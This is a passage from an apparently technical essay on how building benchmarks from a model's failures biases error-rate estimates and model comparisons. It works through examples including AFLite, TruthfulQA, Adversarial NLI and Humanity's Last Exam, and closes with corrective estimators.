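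Schröder concludes that the first-round gain on the original exam was largely due to selection. That is probably right, but there may be another cause. Accuracy on the original exam rose by almost 12 points, three times as much as on the failed programs in the new exam. The original exam used 25 program templates and the new exam used 78, so the first round may have taught the model something about those 25. Later rounds clearly helped. After the third, accuracy on the new exam had doubled to 16.7%, while the number of correct answers on the original exam had risen about eighteenfold, from 12 to an average of 219.

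Selecting on some runs and measuring on others also shows the effect, without any training. SkillsBench tests whether coding agents do better with "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts they can load, by running each agent on each task with and without them. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 runs. These covered 1,421 pairings of an agent setup with a task, each with at most three runs per condition.

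One study used some of its runs to select the pairings in which skills seemed to do harm. Skills lowered the score by an average of 56.2 points in those runs, but by 9.9 points (interval 2.7 to 16.8) in held-out runs of the same pairings. Some of the harm therefore seems to be real, but most of the initial loss did not recur.

Selecting for success has the opposite effect. When Zhang and Long chose pairings in which the agent succeeded at least 80% of the time without skills, loading skills appeared to lower the score by 16.1 points. In held-out runs, the difference was only 0.5 points and was not clearly different from zero. The agents had been lucky in the runs used for selection, which made the runs with skills look worse.

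### What validation on the selected items estimates

Holdout, k-fold and leave-one-out validation do not correct for the selection. Suppose an evaluator sets aside 136 of the 680 items at random and takes fresh draws on them. The holdout is a random sample of the benchmark, so her expected error rate for the screening model is 37.3%. With a finished model, five-fold and leave-one-out validation both reduce to the average over all 680 items, which is also 37.3%. If she reuses the draws from selection, all three methods give 100%.

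Retraining a model for each fold does not help either. The estimate still describes only requests that the screening model failed, because the other 9,320 aren't in any fold.

Fresh draws lower the measured error rate from 100% to 37.3% because they replace the chance failures that got some items included. They don't correct the remaining gap between 37.3% and 6.8%, which comes from the selection of items. Splitting the items into folds corrects neither the chance failures nor the selection.

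Zhang and Long demonstrate the first problem with rules for deciding when an agent should load skills. One rule is to skip them if the agent already succeeds at least 80% of the time without them. Others use random forests, which combine many small decision trees, to predict whether skills will help. The forests made their predictions by ten-fold cross-validation over the pairings. Zhang and Long compared each rule with always loading skills, in percentage points:

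| Rule | Scored on the same runs | Same, with condition labels shuffled | Scored on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip skills if success without them is at least 80% | +2.9 | +4.5 | +0.1 |
| Forest aiming for the largest gain | +3.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 |
| Forest avoiding losses | +2.1 | +5.7 | −0.3 |
| Choose whichever condition scored higher | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.6 |

Shuffling the labels removes any real effect of skills, so every gain in the middle column is an artefact. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 70% of the time whether or not it has skills. There is a 34% chance that all three runs without skills succeed. When they do, the first rule skips the skills and is credited with a 100% success rate instead of the real 70%. Cross-validation over pairings cannot correct this, because it uses the same lucky runs to choose what the rule does in a pairing and to score that choice. Holding out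 runs within each pairing can correct it, and doing so eliminated the gains.

### Why failures alone cannot give the pool rate

An evaluator cannot reconstruct the missing items from the benchmark, however many draws they take. Suppose the pool gains another 10,000 requests that neither the screening model nor the new model ever fails. The pool error rate halves for both models, from 6.8% to 3.4% for the screening model and from 4.8% to 2.4% for the new model. But the screening model passes all the added requests, so none of them can enter the benchmark, and its number of items, mixture and scores stay the same.

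Any estimate computed only from the benchmark's items and scores must have the same average over repeated sampling for both pools. An unbiased estimate of the screening model's pool error rate would have to average 6.8% for the first pool and 3.4% for the second, so no such estimate exists. This holds for any formula, including one that uses k-fold validation, a statistical model of item difficulty or a fixed divisor. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around conversations that existing models handled poorly, so they have the same limit.

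Knowing the size of the original pool allows an unbiased estimate of the error rate for the screening model only. If the builder reports that this model failed 680 of 10,000 candidate items, then 680/10,000 is an unbiased estimate of its error rate on the pool. This estimate doesn't require a fresh draw, because the builder scored the model once on every candidate and the 10,000 includes the items it got right.

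The evaluator knows the new model's error rate only on the 6.8% of candidates that entered the benchmark. Its failures there make up 0.068 × 0.226, or about 1.5%, of the pool. The model might pass all of the other 93.2% or fail all of them, so its pool error rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 94.7%. Only knowledge from outside the benchmark can make the extremes implausible. Narrowing the range requires evidence about some of the items that the screening model passed, and corrections for selection depend on the same kind of evidence.

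### New faults on items that the old model passed

A new model can be worse than its predecessor on the pool and still score better on the predecessor's failures. Suppose the new model in the example also has a new fault that makes it always fail 500 of the 9,000 easy requests. Its pool error rate rises from 4.8% to 9.7%, above the old model's 6.8%.

The old model failed easy requests only 2% of the time, so about 10 of these 500 requests are in the benchmark. They raise the new model's benchmark error rate from 22.6% to 24.0%, still far lower than the old model's 37.3%. If the old model had never failed those 500 requests, none of them would be in the benchmark and the new fault would not affect the score.

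Changes of this kind are common in practice. For *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave four small language models the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each, to compare two older models with their successors. A question counted as reliably changed if the difference in accuracy was larger than the estimated measurement error would explain. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but there were much larger movements in both directions:

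| Llama 3's accuracy on the question | Questions | Reliably better with Llama 3.1 | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 454 | 163 | 0 |
| 80–100% | 187 | 0 | 105 |

These counts leave out questions on which both versions were always right or always wrong. A benchmark built from Llama 3's failures would contain many questions from the first row and few from the second, so it would record most of the gains and miss most of the losses. Some of the pattern is regression to the mean, and a question that starts near 0% has little room to get worse. But the losses also clustered by subject, as Llama 3.1 improved in law, economics and psychology but got worse in physics.

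Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points but fell reliably on 254 of the 2,000 questions. Cacioli reports that this count was below 299, the cut-off for what randomly shuffling the two versions could produce. Swapping the two versions' results at random on each of the 560 changed questions would give almost exactly that cut-off. The test therefore probably shows only that losses did not outnumber gains by more than chance, not that the losses were noise. Accuracy on half of the changed questions moved by about 90 percentage points or more, far too much for ten draws per version to produce by chance.

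All four models in this study are small, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, not safety, so safety updates may cause new failures at a quite different rate. A developer who tests only on old failures cannot measure that rate.

### Comparing other models with the screening model

In the McNemar test that OpenAI uses, b is the number of items that only the new model fails. If the old model is the screening model and the evaluator uses its recorded results, b must be zero. The old model failed every item, so no item can count against the new model.

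This makes the test meaningless. If the evaluator enters the old model under a new name and samples its answers again, the model will pass about 426 of the 680 items. The result is then 426 wins and no losses for the renamed model, which would count as overwhelming evidence that it is better than the old one, even though they are the same model.

Schröder's exam came close to this extreme. The untrained model had answered only 12 programs correctly, so each trained copy could do worse than it on at most 12. After the first round of training, the four copies had 422 wins and 8 losses in total. Each copy passed a paired test with a p-value below 10⁻²¹. On the unfiltered exam, none of the four passed the same kind of test.

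Taking fresh draws from both models removes this flaw, and two identical models will then have the same expected score. The comparison can still be unfair to the screening model if the other model has different weaknesses. Suppose a second model also has 1,000 hard requests and 9,000 easy ones, but all of its hard requests are easy for the screening model. Both models have a pool error rate of 6.8%, but on the 680 items, the second model's error rate is only 3.4%, compared with 37.3% for the screening model. Screening with the second model instead would reverse the results.

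Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of screening model matters. They used 18 language models and four tasks. Two tasks asked whether one sentence follows from another, and two were multiple-choice tests of common sense. They filtered each test set with a method called AFLite, which works in rounds:

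1. Use a partly trained version of the screening model to convert every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using those numbers as inputs.
3. Remove the test items that a large enough share of the classifiers get right, and repeat with what remains.

Phang and colleagues repeated this with each of the 18 models as the screening model. They then scored separately trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set. On MNLI, one of the sentence tasks, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%.

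The filtered sets also ranked the models inconsistently. On the common-sense tasks, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on which model did the filtering. On the sentence tasks, strong filters greatly distorted the order. Phang and colleagues point out that this distortion is partly noise, because most models then scored between 35% and 45% and a few items could change a model's rank.

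Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank on the items left after that model was used to filter them. Nearly all of the models fell, most by several places, and none rose. Only the weakest models, which had no room to fall, kept their rank. Noise does not explain this pattern. The scored version of each model was trained separately from the version used for filtering, so the penalty also applies to close relatives of a screening model. A developer who screens with one version and tests the next can expect some of the same penalty.

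Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance on the questions from those rounds, so its score reflects how the writers chose the questions as well as how hard the questions were. Phang and colleagues did not draw a firm conclusion from this part of their study because they had only two target models to examine.

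The 18 models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and most were designed to classify text rather than generate it, so the size of the penalty may differ for current models. The penalty comes from the covariance between the two sets of failures, which does not depend on the size or type of model. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and never using the screening model to measure how hard the benchmark is. They also suggest screening with several models, which would spread the disadvantage without removing it.

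### Two checks that found no clear bias

More recent benchmark builders have checked whether the models they used in construction had an unfair advantage or disadvantage, and found no clear one. However, their selection rules and comparisons differed.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, built a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests. Language models wrote 3,350 candidate questions, and a second group of five models answered them. Liu, Li and colleagues kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of the five refused. Refusing is the correct response, so they kept items because models passed them. They aimed to discard harmless questions, but the rule also discards harmful questions that four or five of the models answered. Those are some of the worst failures, so the benchmark probably underestimates error rates.

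The builders then turned the questions into conversations that gradually pressure a model to comply. To check for bias, they compared 15 models from the same five families as the filtering models with three models from other families, on a safety scale from 1 to 10:

| Family | Models tested | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
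| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Families not used for filtering | 3 | 6.17 |

Two of the five filtering families scored well above the comparison group, and the other three scored close to it or below it. Liu and colleagues argue that a real filtering advantage would have raised all five, and that Claude and GPT models are simply safer. That is plausible, but three comparison models are too few to settle it. One test found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.30). Another method gave an interval of 0.03 to 2.11 points in favour of the filtering families, so a large advantage remains possible.

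The choice of model clearly did matter in one respect. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that a Claude model had written than on other conversations, after adjustment for question difficulty and each model's general safety. Gemini and Qwen models showed no such difference. As Liu and colleagues say, this is evidence that models have no advantage on their own family's conversations. It also suggests that attacks written by a model can work unusually well on other models in its family.

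For *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used language models to write programming tasks and tests of whether the resulting web software works and is secure. They built 40 tasks with one group of models and 40 more with a separate group. Six models that helped build neither set served as controls. The researchers fitted a line to the control models' scores on the two sets to adjust for one set being harder. Neither group of builder models fell systematically on one side of the line. All the models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with rank correlations of 0.93 for working software and 0.91 for software that was also secure.

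This design is better than comparing families because it compares each model with itself across the two sets. A line fitted to six models can still miss a moderate bias. High rank correlations are also easier to get when the models differ a lot in ability, and these models ranged from a small Qwen model to Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

These results don't conflict with those of Phang and colleagues. In AutoBaxBuilder, a task stayed if at least one sample solution passed all the functional tests, and a security test stayed if it distinguished a vulnerable program from a repaired one. No rule removed a task because a model had solved it, so there was little reason for the builder models to be at a disadvantage. AFLite, by contrast, removed items because the screening model answered them easily, and it usually removed more than half of the test set. The two recent checks give some reassurance about using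 models to write and validate items, but neither covers what happens when a builder keeps only the items that a model failed.

### How selection concentrates faulty items

Some items have a wrong reference answer or a test that rejects correct solutions. Models nearly always fail these, so selection by failure is especially likely to keep them.

Suppose 100 of the 9,000 easy requests in the example are faulty, which is 1% of the whole pool, and every response to them counts as a failure. After screening on a single draw, the benchmark has about 500 hard items, 178 easy ones and all 100 faulty ones. Faulty items then make up 13% of the benchmark, so even a perfect model would have a 13% error rate. Requiring repeated failures removes items that got in by bad luck, but it also raises the faulty share, to 28% if the model must fail twice and 99% if it must fail ten times in a row.

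OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs, according to a news report by Moen (2026). The benchmark has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model passes a problem if its code passes the project's tests. Moen and the website Useful Machines both report that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead.

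That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark even if every other problem is sound. If someone had made a "hard" version of SWE-bench Verified from these 138 problems, more than half of its items would have been flawed. Many failures on it would have been weak evidence about a model's ability to write software. Some successes might have been misleading too. Moen reports that OpenAI found signs that leading models had trained on the benchmark's solutions, and when a test rejects other correct solutions, a model that passes may have memorized the expected one.

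Impossible tasks also gradually become a larger share of the failures on any benchmark as models improve. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Suppose 37 of the tasks, about 5%, were impossible to pass because of faulty tests. They would have made up 7% of the failures at the start and 26% at the end. A builder who collects the failures of a strong model therefore needs to check them more carefully than one who collects the failures of a weak model.

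In SkillsBench as well, Zhang and Long found three tasks with this kind of fault, where the grader enforced a requirement that the instructions didn't mention. One asked for the distance to an earthquake and accepted only answers within 10 metres of a figure calculated with a particular map projection. Without skills, agents averaged 5.0% on the three tasks, compared with 30.1% across the benchmark. A filter that kept tasks the agents failed would have kept nearly all of these results.

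Phang and colleagues found a milder version of this in their filtered sets. Five people had labelled each item in both sentence tasks, and the stronger the screening model, the less these people agreed on the items that survived. Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because some sentences are ambiguous and others are difficult. But scoring a model against the majority label counts every different answer as an error, whatever the cause. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and testing whether a model can predict the distribution of people's answers.

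Checking only the failures also misses tests that are too lenient, because the incorrect answers they pass look like successes. Tests that are too strict produce failures, so an auditor will examine them. Von Arx and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two independent sets of tests on the same programs and investigating the tasks where the results differed most. In one task, the original test had confused seconds with milliseconds, so it failed almost every program except a few that got the timing wrong. An auditor with only one set of tests can check a random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

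## Questions written by people who have seen the model fail

Someone who writes new questions after watching a model fail draws on what she has learned about the model, and nobody has a record of the questions she could have written instead. Her questions have no inclusion probabilities, so an evaluator cannot correct the benchmark's error rate by weighting them. By contrast, a builder who filters a list of candidate questions can keep the list and count what the filter removed.

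Suppose a model fails 2% of ordinary questions but 60% of questions about folk remedies. A writer tries 20 questions on mixed subjects, notices a bad answer about putting butter on burns, and writes 100 more questions about folk remedies. The model fails about 60 of them. That failure rate is an unbiased estimate for the questions she would write about folk remedies, but it doesn't measure how often people ask such questions. Her benchmark would be the same whether they make up 1% of the pool and account for 0.6 percentage points of its error rate, or make up 0.01% and account for 0.006 points.

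Keeping her rejected drafts would show how often the model failed on her drafts, but it would not solve this, because she chose the subject of most of them after seeing the first failure. If she had noticed a bad answer about time zones instead, she would have written 100 questions about time zones, probably with a different failure rate.

Writers who have never used the model don't have a list of all possible questions either. Raji and colleagues argue that even broad benchmarks such as ImageNet (for recognizing objects in pictures) and GLUE (for understanding language) consist of whatever tasks their builders had at hand, chosen without a theory of the ability being tested. But a writer who hasn't seen the model fail has no particular reason to concentrate on its faults.

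### TruthfulQA's two groups of questions

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They first sampled several answers to each draft question from their screening model, the largest GPT-3, and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used this experience to write another 380 "unfiltered" questions, which they did not test on GPT-3. They do not report how many drafts they discarded, so GPT-3's failure rate on the drafts is unknown.

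Lin and colleagues judged each answer on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), counting "no comment" as true. They published averages for the whole set and for the unfiltered questions, from which the filtered averages follow. Converted to error rates, with model sizes in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters, the results are:

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Difference (points) |
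|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (screening model) | 85.6% | 71.6% | 14.0 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 69.7% | 68.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 350M | 71.2% | 62.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-J 6B | 76.2% | 71.3% | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 71.1% | 70.2% | 0.9 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 60.4% | 62.5% | −2.1 |

The average difference across the 13 other models that Lin and colleagues tested was 2.5 points, so about 11 of GPT-3's 14 points seem to be specific to the screening model. The standard error of GPT-3's difference is roughly 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

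The penalty also depends on the prompt. The filter used a standard question-and-answer prompt. When Lin and colleagues instead prompted the same GPT-3 model to avoid common myths and to answer only when certain, its error rates were 42.2% on the filtered questions and 40.5% on the unfiltered ones. The difference fell from 14.0 points to 1.7, so the filter had mostly selected questions that were hard for GPT-3 with the standard prompt.

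This comparison gives a rough measure of the effect of filtering. It cannot measure the effect of having seen the model fail, because the same three people wrote both groups of questions and had seen GPT-3's failures before they wrote the unfiltered group. The 71.6% is therefore not an estimate for questions by people who knew nothing about GPT-3. The measure of filtering is rough because the writers may have moved on to other subjects or become better at fooling GPT-3. If they had become better, the unfiltered questions would be harder than the early drafts, and the 14 points would understate the effect of filtering.

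Filtering also affected part of the paper's best-known result, that larger models were less truthful. On all 817 questions, the error rate in the GPT-3 family rose with every increase in size, from 67.0% to 79.1%. On the unfiltered questions, it rose to 74.2% for the 6.7B model and then fell to 71.6% for the largest. That fall is small enough to be chance, but the final rise appears only when the filtered questions are included. The broader finding holds up better. On the unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 model still did 9.4 points worse than the smallest. In the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used for filtering, the error rate on these questions rose from 61.6% for the smallest model to 71.3% for the largest.

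Lin and colleagues also checked whether odd wording was causing the errors. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies originated instead of fortune cookies. The largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models did well on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Both results suggest that the misconceptions cause most of the errors. They also show how much the error rate depends on the writer's choices, since changing a word or two can turn a hard question into an easy one.

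### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI; Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) asked writers to fool a model directly. The model's task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Each writer was given a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the writer saw the probabilities the model gave to the three labels. Writers could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people then checked whether the statements that fooled the model fitted their labels.

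After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and used it as the screening model for the next round. From the second round on, they trained several copies with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

Each round's test set contains only statements that fooled the model and passed the check. But Nie and colleagues also recorded the attempts that failed to fool it, so the screening model's error rate before and after selection is known:

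| Round | Screening model | Errors, share of attempts | Confirmed errors, share of attempts | Error rate on the round's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 100% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 80.7% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 79.6% |

In round 2, the model made a confirmed error on one attempt in 12 but got four out of five test statements wrong, a difference of 73 percentage points. Random guessing would get two out of three wrong. The rate on attempts is not a pool error rate either, because the writers were paid a bonus for fooling the model and adjusted each attempt to the model's last response. Nie and colleagues treat it as a measure of model quality, provided that the writers stay equally good and the passages equally difficult. But round 3 added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed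 error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%.

The share of doubtful items among the apparent failures was larger for stronger models, as in other failure-selected benchmarks. Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent failures in round 1, but only 49% in each of the later rounds. Without the check, about half of the items counted as failures in those later rounds would have been disputed or mislabelled.

The screening model, RoBERTa, was also at a disadvantage against the older BERT. RoBERTa does better on ordinary tests of this task, but on the round 2 test set the original BERT had an error rate of 71.1%, almost 10 points lower than RoBERTa's. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same disadvantage in AdversarialQA, a reading test that writers built in a similar way.

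### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered contributors $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper of the same name. *Nature* later published a peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), under the names of the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors.

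Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer passed if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question passed if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Expert reviewers then helped contributors improve these questions and selected the best. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions, and the organizers keep another set private.

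The models therefore failed about 19% of attempts. On the final questions, GPT-4o failed 97.3% and o1 failed 92.0%. These rates are not quite comparable with the 19%, because an attempt normally passed only if all the models failed, so a single model's error rate on the attempts could be well above 19%. For example, if one model failed 40% of attempts and another solved half of those, only 20% would pass.

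An attempt may also be a revision of an earlier question. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to revise a question, for instance by adding answer choices, if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. If each revision leaves the difficulty unchanged and the models have a 20% chance of all failing the question on each attempt, there is a 67% chance that they all fail it on at least one of five attempts. Most of the final questions can't have got through this way, though, because leading models still failed over 90% of them when Phan and colleagues ran the models again.

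Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the scores above zero to noise between runs, which is an example of regression to the mean. They chose not to filter the questions again, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The question format supports this warning. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each. A program that guessed at random on these and got every other question wrong would score up to 4.8% on average. GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 2.7% and 4.6%, so their ranking is weak evidence of differences in their knowledge.

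Selection can also distort measures of confidence. Phan and colleagues asked each model how sure it was of its answers and found calibration errors of 73 to 89 points, which they interpret as a sign of confident fabrication. Suppose a model says it is 80% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, which is perfect calibration. If a benchmark keeps only the 200 questions the model got wrong, the model will be 80% sure and always wrong on that benchmark. The models may well be overconfident on academic questions in general, but the large errors on this exam don't establish that.

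### Checking the answer keys

Selecting questions that models fail tends to keep those with wrong reference answers, and Humanity's Last Exam may have many of them. Phan and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organization. According to the audit's title, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. If that is right, even a perfect expert would score only about 70% on those subjects.

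Contributors could have produced this many errors without being careless. About 186 of every 1,000 attempts passed the model check. If 56 of the 1,000 had wrong answers and the models failed all of them, those 56 would make up 30% of the questions that passed. An error rate of under 6% among the attempts would therefore be enough, assuming that chemistry and biology questions passed at the average rate and that reviewers rejected sound and faulty questions equally often. Reviewers probably rejected faulty questions more often, in which case the original error rate was higher.

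TruthfulQA seems to have a more reliable answer key. Lin and colleagues asked one outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with the key on 7%. Another answered 250 questions with internet access and got 6% wrong according to the key. Both spent less than two minutes per question, and Lin and colleagues suspect that many of the disagreements were slips. They reworded 43 questions and estimate that people would dispute 2% to 6% of their judgments. Each question concerns a fairly well-known misconception and has a published source, so the key is easier to check than the answer to a new research-level question.

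### Why questions by one writer count for less

Writers have favourite subjects, phrasings and tricks, so a model's results on two questions by the same person tend to be correlated. If each writer contributes m questions and the correlation between two of them is ρ, a set of n questions is about as informative as

n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent questions for estimating the error rate on questions by writers of this kind. Three people wrote TruthfulQA. If each wrote a third of the questions and ρ was only 0.02, the 817 questions would be worth about 127 independent ones.

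A benchmark with many contributors can have the same problem if a few of them wrote a large share of the questions. Suppose 1,000 people write 2,500 questions and ρ is 0.1. If they all contribute about equally, the questions give about as much information as 2,170 independent ones. If ten people write 50 each and the other 990 write about two each, that number falls to about 1,210. Humanity's Last Exam ranks its co-authors by how many of their questions the organizers accepted, so contributions were clearly unequal.

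Questions about the same weakness are related too, even if different people wrote them. In the folk-remedy example, a single repair could turn most of the 60 failures into passes. A developer who trains on a random half of those 100 questions and tests on the other half will learn little about any other weakness.

### Leaving out a writer, a round or a weakness

Group-wise folds can hold out all of one writer's questions at a time. Leave-one-author-out validation estimates the error rate on questions by a new writer with the same instructions and the same view of the model's failures. ANLI provides something close to this, because Nie and colleagues used some writers' statements only for testing:

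| Model | Trained on ANLI? | Error rate, all test statements | Error rate, statements by test-only writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 80.2% | 80.1% |
| BERT | Yes | 49.5% | 53.7% |
| RoBERTa | No | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 46.3% | 50.3% |

Before training on ANLI, neither model had a higher error rate on statements by writers whose work appears only in the test set. After training, the error rates on those statements were about 4 points higher than on the full test set, probably because the models had learned some of the other writers' habits. The gap between new and familiar writers must be larger than that, because the full test set includes the new writers' statements.

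Holding out a whole round makes a bigger difference. After BERT had trained on the first two rounds, its error rate on the third was 66.6%, no better than guessing. Adding the third round's training data lowered it to 53.9%. A random split of all three rounds would put statements from the third in the training data and give an error rate near 53.9%. Part of the improvement may come from having more data, since the third round more than doubled the ANLI training data. But a developer who expects a new wave of attacks should plan for an error rate closer to 66.6%. Even this forecast is uncertain, because three rounds provide very few independent results.

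Leaving out one weakness at a time would estimate how well a repair carries over to weaknesses not used in training, but it is hard to decide where one weakness ends and another begins. TruthfulQA has 38 categories, such as health, law and finance, but Lin and colleagues designed the questions in all of them to exploit the same tendency to repeat popular falsehoods. Holding out the health questions would therefore test whether a repair carries over to a new subject rather than to a new weakness.

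For a finished model, grouping the questions by writer does not change the average, but it can show what drives the score. Suppose ten writers contribute equal numbers of questions, and nine find error rates of 20% while the tenth finds 90%. The average is 27%, and removing the tenth writer lowers it to 20%. The tenth writer has probably found a fault that the others missed. The evaluator should report that fault separately, because they cannot weight it correctly without knowing how often such questions occur.

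### Blind writers and second teams

Blind writers work from a written specification without seeing any of the model's answers, so they don't aim their questions at that model's known faults. The specification might set the subjects, length, difficulty and rules for acceptable answers. If the writers are a random sample of suitable people, the model's average error rate on their questions is an unbiased estimate of its error rate on all the questions such people would write from that specification. This can still differ from the error rate in real use, because users don't follow a specification. Complete blindness is also hard to achieve now that most potential writers have seen some chatbot make mistakes.

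A researcher could measure the effect of seeing failures by randomly assigning people to write questions with or without access to the model's answers, then testing the model on all the questions from both groups. TruthfulQA, ANLI and Humanity's Last Exam did not include such a comparison. At error rates near 70%, a study would need about 330 independent questions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. If each person wrote ten questions, and the model's errors on the same writer's questions had a correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 480 questions from 48 writers.

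The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam might be able to run a less expensive test by using their logs to compare each contributor's first attempt, made before she had seen any results from the check, with her later ones. This comparison would be less clean than a randomized one, because many later attempts are revisions of questions that the models solved.

If a second team writes questions from the same specification, the difference between the two scores shows how much the result depends on who wrote the questions, although two teams provide only one such difference. The retro-holdout for TruthfulQA is similar, but its writers based their questions on the originals. Agreement between teams supports the result only for the pool that the specification describes. If the specification requires questions that fool the model, both teams may find an error rate of 80% even though the model rarely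 fails on the wider pool.

### Finding faults and measuring how common they are

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that the benchmarks are meant to find faults, not to measure how common those faults are. Lin and colleagues make this point about TruthfulQA, which they describe as testing for a weakness instead of performance on a useful task. They add that it may over- or underestimate the truthfulness of a deployed system because its questions did not come from one. Writers who have seen the model fail have an advantage in finding faults because they know where to look, and one reproducible failure is enough to prove that a fault exists.

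The reply is less convincing for Humanity's Last Exam, because Phan and colleagues also present it as a precise measure of the gap between models and experts. The 92% error rate for o1 shows that experts could write thousands of questions that it answered incorrectly, apart from those with faulty answers. It does not show that o1 would fail 92% of the questions experts might ask in their own fields. The results on the attempts suggest the rate would be much lower, even for questions written to be hard.

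Tests with live writers can also measure how much work it takes to make a model fail, which does not depend on how often ordinary users would trigger the fault. In ANLI, writers needed an average of 199 seconds for each confirmed failure in the first round, 355 seconds in the second, and 337 seconds for Wikipedia passages in the third. By this measure, the second model was harder to fool than the first, but the third was no harder than the second. For a safety test, the time an attacker needs may be more useful than a failure rate on ordinary requests, because attackers can keep trying until something works. To estimate that time without bias, a developer would have to recruit people similar to the expected attackers, give them the same access and incentives, and include the time of those who gave up.

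## Estimators that correct for how items were chosen

When a builder filters a fixed list of candidates, an evaluator's ability to undo the selection depends on what the builder recorded. With one sampled response per request, the screening model fails about 680 of the 10,000 requests in the pool, an error rate of 6.8%. The new model's error rate is 4.8% on the whole pool and 22.6% on those 680 requests.

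### Fresh draws and the screening count

The least demanding correction needs only the benchmark itself. The evaluator ignores the responses that selected the n items, samples new ones and averages the errors:

(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

This estimate is unbiased only for the selected items. A cached answer does not count as a new draw. With one draw per item, the standard error for the new model is about 1.5 points.

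If the candidates were a random sample from the pool, the number screened also gives the screening model's error rate on the pool, 680/10,000 or 6.8%. The standard error is 0.25 percentage points.

The rule for keeping items determines which failure rate the count estimates. If the builder keeps only requests that the model fails in both of two draws, she ends up with about 254, and 254/10,000 estimates the chance of failing twice in a row. A question that gets several attempts, like the revised ones in Humanity's Last Exam, also has more than one chance to count as a failure. If the builder screens until she has 680 failures, the last candidate is always a failure, so the ratio of failures to candidates screened is slightly too high on average. Leaving out the last candidate corrects this, so if she stopped at the 10,000th, the unbiased estimate is 679/9,999.

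### Testing a sample of the discarded items

An evaluator can estimate the new model's pool error rate by also testing it on a random sample of the 9,320 requests that the old model passed. The estimate is

(share selected × error rate on selected items) + (share discarded × error rate on sampled discards).

The new model fails 3.5% of the discards on average, so the expected result is 0.068 × 22.6% + 0.932 × 3.5% = 4.8%. With 500 discards, the standard error is about 0.8 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the discards, because they make up 93% of the pool and the model fails only 17 or 18 of the 500.

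This sample also detects new faults. In the earlier variant where the new model always fails 500 easy requests, about 26 of the 500 sampled discards would trigger the fault, and the estimate would average 9.7%, the true rate.

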